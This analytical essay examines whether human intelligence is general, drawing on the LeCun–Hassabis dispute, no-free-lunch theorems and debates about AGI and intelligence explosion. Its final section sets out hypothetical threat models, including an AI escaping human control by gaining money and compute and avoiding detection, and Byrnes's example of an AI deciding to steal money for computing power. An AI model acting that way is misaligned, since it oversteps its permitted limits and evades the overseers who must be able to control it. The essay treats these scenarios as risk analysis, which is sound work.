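Definitions of AGI usually rely on people as proof that a general intelligence can exist. If people are specialists, the term loses its only accepted example. LeCun defended the view that people are specialists in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (15 December 2025). He said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reports. They disagree partly about terminology, but each also makes claims about what people can learn.

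### The case that people are specialists

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun describes human intelligence as whatever evolved because it helped us survive. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and Goldfeder and colleagues take it as a sign that we find things easy because they mattered to our ancestors, not because they are simple.

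LeCun gives a more detailed argument in an older interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Each optic nerve carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed random way. All the information would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly with their neighbours. LeCun is certain that even someone who got this device in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people.

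He then treats each fibre as either on or off, and asks how many ways there are to sort the possible patterns into two classes. Ten fibres have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Each pattern can go into either class, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A million fibres have N = 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^N ways to sort them. (In the clip, LeCun gives the number of patterns as the number of ways to sort them, which makes his own case look far weaker than it is.)

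A brain that stores 10¹⁶ bits, a generous estimate, has at most 2^(10¹⁶) different states, each of which computes at most one function. The brain can therefore compute at most a share of 2^(10¹⁶ − N) of the 2^N functions. Because N is far larger than 10¹⁶, this share is practically zero. It remains tiny even if the brain only has to be right on 90% of patterns. Each state can then approximate up to about 2^(0.47N) functions, but the brain still covers less than one function in 2^(N/2).

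LeCun thinks people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the tasks it doesn't cover. His example is a container of gas. We describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature, but a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description would need six numbers for each molecule's position and momentum. Physicists treat everything they don't know about these motions as heat or entropy. LeCun suggests the motions might have a strong structure that our brains cannot perceive.

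Goldfeder and colleagues, a group that includes LeCun, also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult, and LeCun tells Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most of us. He attributes this to our limited memory. If each position allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶ = 729 million lines of play.

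The chess argument shows that whether a player is "good at chess" depends on the comparison, and even the program might look weak beside perfect play. But losing to a specialist at one game doesn't make someone a specialist, just as losing a race to a sprinter doesn't make a decathlete a sprinter. People who use the term "general intelligence" often accept that programs beat people at chess. In a 2014 passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that bats, calculators and chess programs outperform us in narrow domains. He reserves "general intelligence" for what would let machines "substitute for humans across the board".

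### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every computable environment, and nobody in this dispute thinks people have it. Hassabis also accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. He considers an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and foundation models (large AI models adaptable to many uses) as approximate Turing machines, and calls brains "extremely general".

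Hassabis also draws the opposite lesson from chess. Carlsen may not play optimally, because he has finite memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis finds it incredible that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can play as well as they do. He finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and Boeing 747s.

The invention of chess is weak evidence by itself that human intelligence is general, because people invent games that suit their own abilities. A game whose positions all looked like noise would never have become popular. The 747 is better evidence, since its designers could not choose the laws of aerodynamics.

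Goldfeder and colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026. They doubt that the brain is approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program, but argue that even if it were, limited time, memory and attention would let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them".

### Running a program and finding the right one

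Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program, one step at a time. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could too, so this ability doesn't distinguish good learners from bad ones.

The hard part is finding the right program from data. With unlimited paper, anyone can compute both f(x) = x and the cubic rule that fits the same three observations, but the paper doesn't help them choose between the two. Trying programs blindly doesn't work either, because there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and many wrong ones may fit a short record as well as the right one.

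More time and data would not fully solve this problem, because every computable learner has a diagonal sequence that it never learns. If a brain is a kind of Turing machine, it has one too, so the claim that it could learn anything computable is false if taken literally.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. With unlimited paper, a person could follow the instructions of Legg's simple but very slow predictor, which eventually learns practically any sequence that anyone could generate. But at one step per second, reaching the fiftieth bit would take more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that an ability requiring unlimited resources reveals little about real people.

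LeCun makes a similar point about the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. They thought a machine could solve any problem by searching through possible answers, provided it could check each one. LeCun says that Newell and Simon didn't realise how often the search would be too large to finish. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, while twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Delivery drivers still plan reasonable routes through more than twenty stops, because real maps have structure and a nearly shortest route is good enough.

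### Counting functions that nobody needs

LeCun's count gives every function equal weight, so it ignores this kind of structure. As with random strings, almost none of these functions has a description much shorter than a full list of its answers, and that list would have N entries, too many for anyone to write down. Almost all of the functions that a brain cannot compute are therefore patternless, and nobody could state them as tasks.

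No other physical system would do much better. A memory of 10¹⁶ bits could store a table for any function on 53 fibres but not for every function on 54. With 10⁹⁰ bits, the estimate that Hibbard cites for the whole universe, the limit rises only to 298 fibres. People, worms and any computer that could be built all have a share of practically zero, so this measure is not much use for deciding whether people are specialists.

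Goldfeder and colleagues exclude "useless tasks" from the goal they propose in place of AGI. Applying the same exclusion when judging whether human intelligence is general would remove nearly every function in LeCun's count.

The shuffled optic nerve is a better argument because shuffled images still have a structure to learn. Specifying how a million fibres have been rearranged takes only about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Fibres from neighbouring points in the world tend to be active together, so a learner could use the timing of their signals to work out which ones belong side by side. If LeCun is right, the visual cortex can't do this well, and human vision depends on a bias that fits our surroundings.

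That bias might be less restrictive than LeCun thinks. Convolutional networks have a similar bias towards local patterns, and those that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tables still performed well. But a table with a few dozen columns is much simpler than a stream of images, and LeCun claims only that vision would be worse, not useless. A more important objection is that a limit on the visual cortex isn't necessarily a limit on the person. A scientist with a computer and recordings from the shuffled fibres could probably reconstruct the picture.

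It is harder to judge how many blind spots people have. We can't see radio waves or hear most bat calls, but scientists have detected both, and engineers have built radios and sonar. So people can discover things they have no sense for, but we can't tell how many remain because we can list only the ones we have found. LeCun suggests that the molecules in a gas may have some hidden order, but that possibility alone is not evidence that we are missing anything.

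### People and chimpanzees

"General" can also be understood as a comparative term, like "tall". Giraffes are tall compared with goats, not in an absolute sense. Similarly, people may be general in that they can learn many more kinds of things than other animals can. A reader commenting on the newsletter thezvi describes general intelligence as the capability that "humans have but other animals don't", and argues that it exists whatever people call it. The commenter also wonders where else LeCun expects AI systems to operate, if his only objection is that human intelligence is specialised to the physical world.

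Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, and their brains are about a third the size of ours. People have learned algebra, metallurgy and how to put satellites into orbit, none of which chimpanzees have learned, so the difference in what the two species learn is more than a threefold improvement at the same tasks. Natural selection can't have prepared our ancestors for spaceflight, which is less than a century old.

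LeCun himself gives a good example of this ability in his interview with Manyika. Some planets seem to move backwards across the sky, which was very hard to explain with rules based on how the sky looks from Earth. Once astronomers treated Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun, the backward motion became an obvious result of Earth overtaking slower planets. Our ancestors didn't need a model of the solar system to survive, and the view from the ground suggests the wrong one. LeCun also says that people can plan their way through situations they have never faced before.

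A defender of LeCun could reply that spaceflight shares many features with older problems, such as making tools, planning ahead and judging where a thrown object will land. It probably does, and that may be why our abilities carried over. But this also shows why we can't infer that an ability is narrow just because the problems that shaped it were. Evolution may have shaped the brain on a limited set of problems and still produced a learner that works on many others, just as training on three-digit sums can produce a procedure that adds hundred-digit numbers.

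Part of the difference between the species is due to culture rather than the brain, since no one could build a spacecraft without language, writing and what earlier generations learned. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up among people still don't learn algebra.

The comparison also depends on which tasks one includes. Chimpanzees climb better than people, and bats use echolocation, so people don't beat other animals at everything. A list of only climbing and foraging tasks would favour chimpanzees, but a list with many different kinds of problem probably wouldn't.

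Goldfeder and colleagues consider the usual claims about human generality circular, because people define generality in human terms and then treat humanity as the best example of it. This criticism is fair if generality means being able to do whatever people can do, since people meet that standard automatically. But comparing people with chimpanzees isn't circular, because people might have turned out to learn no more than chimpanzees do. Asking whether people can solve the problems they care about isn't circular either, since they care about curing Alzheimer's disease and predicting earthquakes and so far can do neither.

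### What each position predicts

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised. He told Manyika that machines will without question one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Hassabis grants that finite systems have to specialise.

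Hassabis and LeCun also seem to value the same thing. Hassabis uses "general" to mean general learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, published after Google's 2026 developer conference, reports that LeCun cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

An experiment could show where their views differ in substance. Suppose the 4,096 cells of a video game on a 64-by-64 grid, like those in ARC-AGI-3, were shuffled in a fixed random way. If LeCun is right about the visual cortex, people who can only look at the screen should do badly even after long practice, although they find the ordinary version easy. On Hassabis's view, people with enough time and a way to keep records should eventually succeed, perhaps by noting which cells tend to change together. Someone who uses "general"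 as a comparison would expect people to learn the shuffled game better than chimpanzees, and to have a similar advantage in other unfamiliar domains.

These predictions are compatible, since LeCun's concerns unaided vision and Hassabis's allows time and records, but each could be wrong. If people soon saw the shuffled game as clearly as the ordinary one, LeCun would be wrong about how much vision depends on the brain's wiring. If people with plenty of time and good records still couldn't work out a game that a simple program could, that would count against Hassabis. And if human advantages over chimpanzees came from many unrelated talents, people would still have an unusually wide range of abilities, but "general intelligence" would not refer to a single capability behind them.

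## What the argument implies for AGI and its risks

Researchers have used the fact that no learner does well on every problem to argue that AGI is impossible, that specialised systems will always beat general ones, that AI can't rapidly improve itself, and that the field should adopt a different goal. The theorems that establish this fact don't support any of these conclusions on their own, because they cover all logically possible problems and AI systems will meet only some of them. Each conclusion needs a further claim about the problems AI systems will meet, or about what people mean by "general".

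### Whether AGI is impossible

People usually answer the claim that AGI is impossible by saying that AGI only has to work in our universe. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, points out that the laws of our universe provide plenty of structure for a learner to exploit, and that it doesn't matter if another method guesses random sequences better.

This reply is right about the theorems, although an orderly universe can still contain intractable problems, such as breaking ciphers or playing against opponents who study a program to beat it. But a machine could fail to break ciphers and still do everything most people mean by AGI. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the relativity claim, because "problems that arise in our universe" is a class of problems, though a vague one.

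In a discussion of the same article, a reader quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thinks worst-case standards are too easy to be interesting. Suppose an adversary who knows your search order hides a prize in one of a thousand boxes. Every order that never repeats a box takes a thousand looks in the worst case, so opening the boxes from left to right is optimal. To do better in practice, you need to know where people tend to hide prizes. Designing a good learner is hard for the same reason, and a theorem about every possible arrangement doesn't help.

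In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests testing an argument against AGI by asking why it doesn't also rule out humans. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, yet people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. If the theorems prevented machines from doing such things, they would have prevented people too. LeCun can answer that people aren't general either. But then "AGI is impossible" means only that machines can't have a property that people also lack, which doesn't limit what machines can achieve.

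### Whether specialists always win

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, made a more careful argument in 2022 on the podcast *The Inside View*. He said the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that is good at literally anything, but acknowledged that "anything" includes many bizarre tasks nobody needs. He said "we don't have a mathematical proof" that the same limit applies to the tasks people care about. He still predicted that no single system would do all of a varied set of tasks such as folding proteins, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials and chatting about your grandmother's latest visit. He accepted that an AI could be as general as a person, and perhaps somewhat more so.

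Restricting the claim to useful tasks turns it into a forecast, which needs evidence about how much those tasks have in common. Richards cited Gato, a DeepMind system that learned many kinds of task, and read its results as showing that training on related tasks helps more than training on everything. This is unsurprising when the amount of training is fixed, since relevant examples usually help more than irrelevant ones, and it doesn't show that a larger system couldn't learn both related and unrelated tasks. Part of the forecast now looks too pessimistic. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject claims that AGI already exists, but they acknowledge that language models are fluent across domains and have solved some open problems in mathematics.

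In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that Richards had the wrong kind of system in mind. Byrnes thinks a system as general as a competent person could acquire skills it lacked. If someone asked it to fold proteins, it could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the literature and try to invent it. Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann thirty years, a computing cluster and all the relevant papers. He might well produce a state-of-the-art protein program, or a robot traffic guard if he also had a robotics lab. Working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same abilities, even though folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common.

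Whether such a system escapes the trade-off between breadth and skill depends partly on how much the tasks share. Suppose that learning any one of ten tasks from scratch takes 100 units of computing, 80 of which go to knowledge that all ten require, such as how to read. Training ten separate specialists takes 1,000 units. A single system that learns the shared knowledge once needs 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 units to reach the same standard on all ten. If the tasks shared nothing, it would need 1,000.

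A specialist that spent all 280 units on one task would probably do even better at it. But the forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* points out that this advantage holds only for a fixed budget and could be very small. Returns eventually diminish, since accuracy on sums can't exceed 100%.

A specialist's advantage also depends on how much time a general system has to prepare. A reader of that post gives the example of a chess program that stores a table of good opening moves. A general game player can't store tables for every possible game, but it can work out the same table if it learns the rules of chess early enough. The specialist keeps its advantage when there is no time for this, such as when an engine fails and the pilot needs an autopilot that can already land the plane.

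A system that builds specialists is still a learner with a bias, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the system and its specialists taken together. It avoids only the practical trade-off, and only on problems that its own methods can solve in the time available.

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on experience with training networks to argue for specialists. Learning several tasks at once can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for a network's capacity or pull its weights in different directions. They therefore doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it specialised internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of its network. That exception greatly weakens their argument, because the user would still have one system that did both jobs. Richards noted that society is good at many things because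 it can call on different specialists. Richards wondered whether an AI that worked this way would count as AGI, and Byrnes answered that it certainly would.

But specialists are only useful together if they can cooperate, which might be difficult. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, considers the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a system that does well in every environment. But he suggests that high performance across many domains might be very hard to produce. In his toy model, a system has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose that systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system is the most powerful. If combining (100, 5, 5) with (5,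 100, 5) produced only (21, 21, 5), the combined system's power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone.

These numbers illustrate a possibility and are not estimates. Armstrong's evidence was that researchers had expected general intelligence since the 1950s but had produced narrow systems, such as chess programs, a *Jeopardy!* champion and self-driving cars. The same reasoning now favours the other side, because language models that do many kinds of work are among the field's greatest successes.

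In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai raised a different objection, that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species that specialised in them, which is hard to explain if training a general intelligence is a poor way to master a field. Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, but that more might not add much. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible.

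### Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each AI designs a better one until machines far surpass people. In 2017 Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet infers from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment, upbringing and problem, so nobody can increase it without limit just by improving the brain.

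Yudkowsky replied that in a world as orderly as ours, some learners are clearly more general than others. He illustrated this with increasingly general ways of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule, the one from the urn example, starts at 50% and adjusts to the flips so far. A person can also spot a pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, while the estimate from Laplace's rule only settles near one third for heads. Solomonoff's predictor, if anyone could run it, would find any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate.

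The extra generality makes predictions only slightly worse in this example. Over 200 flips with 146 heads, which is exactly 73%, the total −log₂ p penalty is about 168 bits for the fixed rule and about 172 for Laplace's rule. With only 14 heads, the fixed rule's penalty rises to about 358 bits, while Laplace's rule has a penalty of about 78. Even on 200 flips with 100 heads and no pattern, Laplace's rule does only about 3.5 bits worse than forecasting 50% every time.

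Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as suited to a class of problems that is very broad in practice, and he doesn't claim that the more general rules win in every conceivable world. He therefore accepts Chollet's point that one has to name the problems, but disagrees about what follows from it.

Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's motor cortex might be fixed, like a rule that always forecasts a 73% chance of heads, or adjustable, like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Both rules start with the same forecast, but after a thousand flips with 70 heads, the adjustable one would forecast 13%. Either way, people with a control panel could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

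Yudkowsky's main objection is that Chollet goes from saying no learner is perfectly general to saying no difference in generality is important. He calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but no suit would protect someone from it. People may not be smarter than octopuses in some absolute sense, but only people have nuclear weapons. Similarly, a proof that every learner needs some experience doesn't show that it needs decades of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

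This charge is fair against anyone who infers a limit on AI's power from the claim that nothing is general. It doesn't apply to Richards, who allows for different levels of generality, or to Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect machines to surpass people.

But AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about science, because Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games quickly, while a chemist has to wait for experiments. Self-play also left KataGo open to the ring attack. Yudkowsky says he is answering only Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

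Chollet also had arguments that don't need the theorem. One is that when part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and suggests that they might speed up progress by a factor of only 50. If s is the share of current research time that faster thinking can't shorten, the overall speed-up is

1/(s + (1 − s)/1,000).

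A 50-fold speed-up requires s to be about 2%. If s were 20%, the speed-up would be just under fivefold. This dispute therefore depends more on how much of AI research consists of waiting for computers to finish than on whether any system is truly general.

Richards had a different doubt about an intelligence explosion. He suspected that an AI very good at writing code might only produce more AIs that were good at writing code. But a series of ever better AI designers would be much of what an intelligence explosion requires, even if they could do nothing else.

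### Whether the field needs a different goal

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they fault seven definitions on these criteria. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because, in their view, human abilities aren't general. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues say nobody could assess whether a system meets this definition without an ever-growing set of tests.

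The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal". Byrnes reads it as "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which can be true even though it sometimes rains there. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters a great deal when it defines the goal of a field. They are right that matching people would be too narrow a goal if machines could also do useful things that people can't, but that wouldn't make the goal inconsistent.

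The charge of infeasibility is also doubtful. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is true if every task needs its own share, but a program that has learned to add can do any number of sums without learning each one separately. Legg and Hutter's definition also gives every agent a score, so it doesn't require an agent to do well in every environment.

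Goldfeder and colleagues describe superhuman adaptable intelligence, their replacement for AGI, in two different ways. Their abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important", but their formal definition covers any task people can do. Under that definition, only tasks beyond human ability must have "utility", a term they admit they haven't defined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and leave the choice to others.

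So "anything important" doesn't specify a distribution, and it is vaguer than some of the definitions it would replace. "Economically valuable work" at least suggests weighting tasks by what people pay for them. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports a more specific version from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who expects an AI that is still uneven in its abilities but can do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, but one could list the computer tasks and test a system on a sample of them.

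Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but an average learning time depends on the weight given to each task, just as an average score does. Someone also has to decide how well a system must do a task before it counts as having learned it, and how to allow for what the system already knew, as Chollet tries to do in his definition. Without that allowance, a system with accounting built in would seem to learn accounting instantly.

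The proposal has the advantage of putting learning ahead of a fixed list of skills, but many people who talk about AGI, including Hassabis, want this too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible, adaptable competence across a wide range of tasks, and that this meaning was broadly stable for years before others weakened it. Goldfeder and colleagues, by contrast, see no consensus on what the term means. LeCun told an audience in India in February 2026 that "adaptability is the hallmark of true intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about the history, LeCun and his co-authors have renamed much of the original idea.

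Goldfeder and colleagues also think their goal favours certain methods, especially world models, which predict how a situation will change and what an action will lead to. The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour world models over language models, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't require any particular architecture. LeCun has a financial interest in world models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March to build them. This is a reason to want evidence from people without a stake in the company, though it doesn't make the argument for world models wrong.

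### Which risks depend on generality

Some dangers require only that an AI be better than people in one domain. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a narrow tool for designing viruses or weapons could be extremely dangerous if someone malicious used it, because that person would supply the goal and the rest of the plan. A system with scores of (100, 5, 5) in Armstrong's model might be brilliant at manipulating people and gaining power but have little idea what to do with that power. An AI that excelled only at AI research could also hasten the development of more capable systems and any risks they bring.

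Other dangers require more breadth. To escape human control and stay free without human help, an AI would have to obtain money and computing power, avoid detection, and respond to whatever people tried next. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent a better solar cell. It works out that it needs more computing power for its simulations, that renting it takes money, and that it could steal the money. A system with knowledge only of semiconductors could not make such a plan.

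Breadth also provides alternatives when a plan fails. Armstrong notes that a narrow system has one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. If each approach independently had a 5% chance of success, a system with twenty would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a first failure would probably alert people, but having alternatives would still help. If people found a gap in a system's abilities in time, they might also be able to use it to stop the system, much as the ring attack beats KataGo.

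Even the risks that require breadth don't require a system that can solve every problem. An AI about as broad as a competent person might be enough if it could copy itself and think much faster. Byrnes notes that computer chips are about ten million times faster than the brain. Even if an AI used them 100,000 times less efficiently, it would think 100 times as fast as a person. This estimate is very rough. The no-free-lunch theorems don't limit copying or speed, and they have no bearing on whether an AI would have harmful goals.

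Richards worries more about people misusing AI than about AI that acts against people's wishes. Byrnes agrees that misuse is a serious problem but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the other risk. The two risks call for different tests. The danger of engineered viruses depends on how well a model does virology, and failure at an unrelated task such as folding laundry doesn't reduce it. To judge whether an AI might escape control, we need to know how it handles long, varied tasks that nobody prepared it for.
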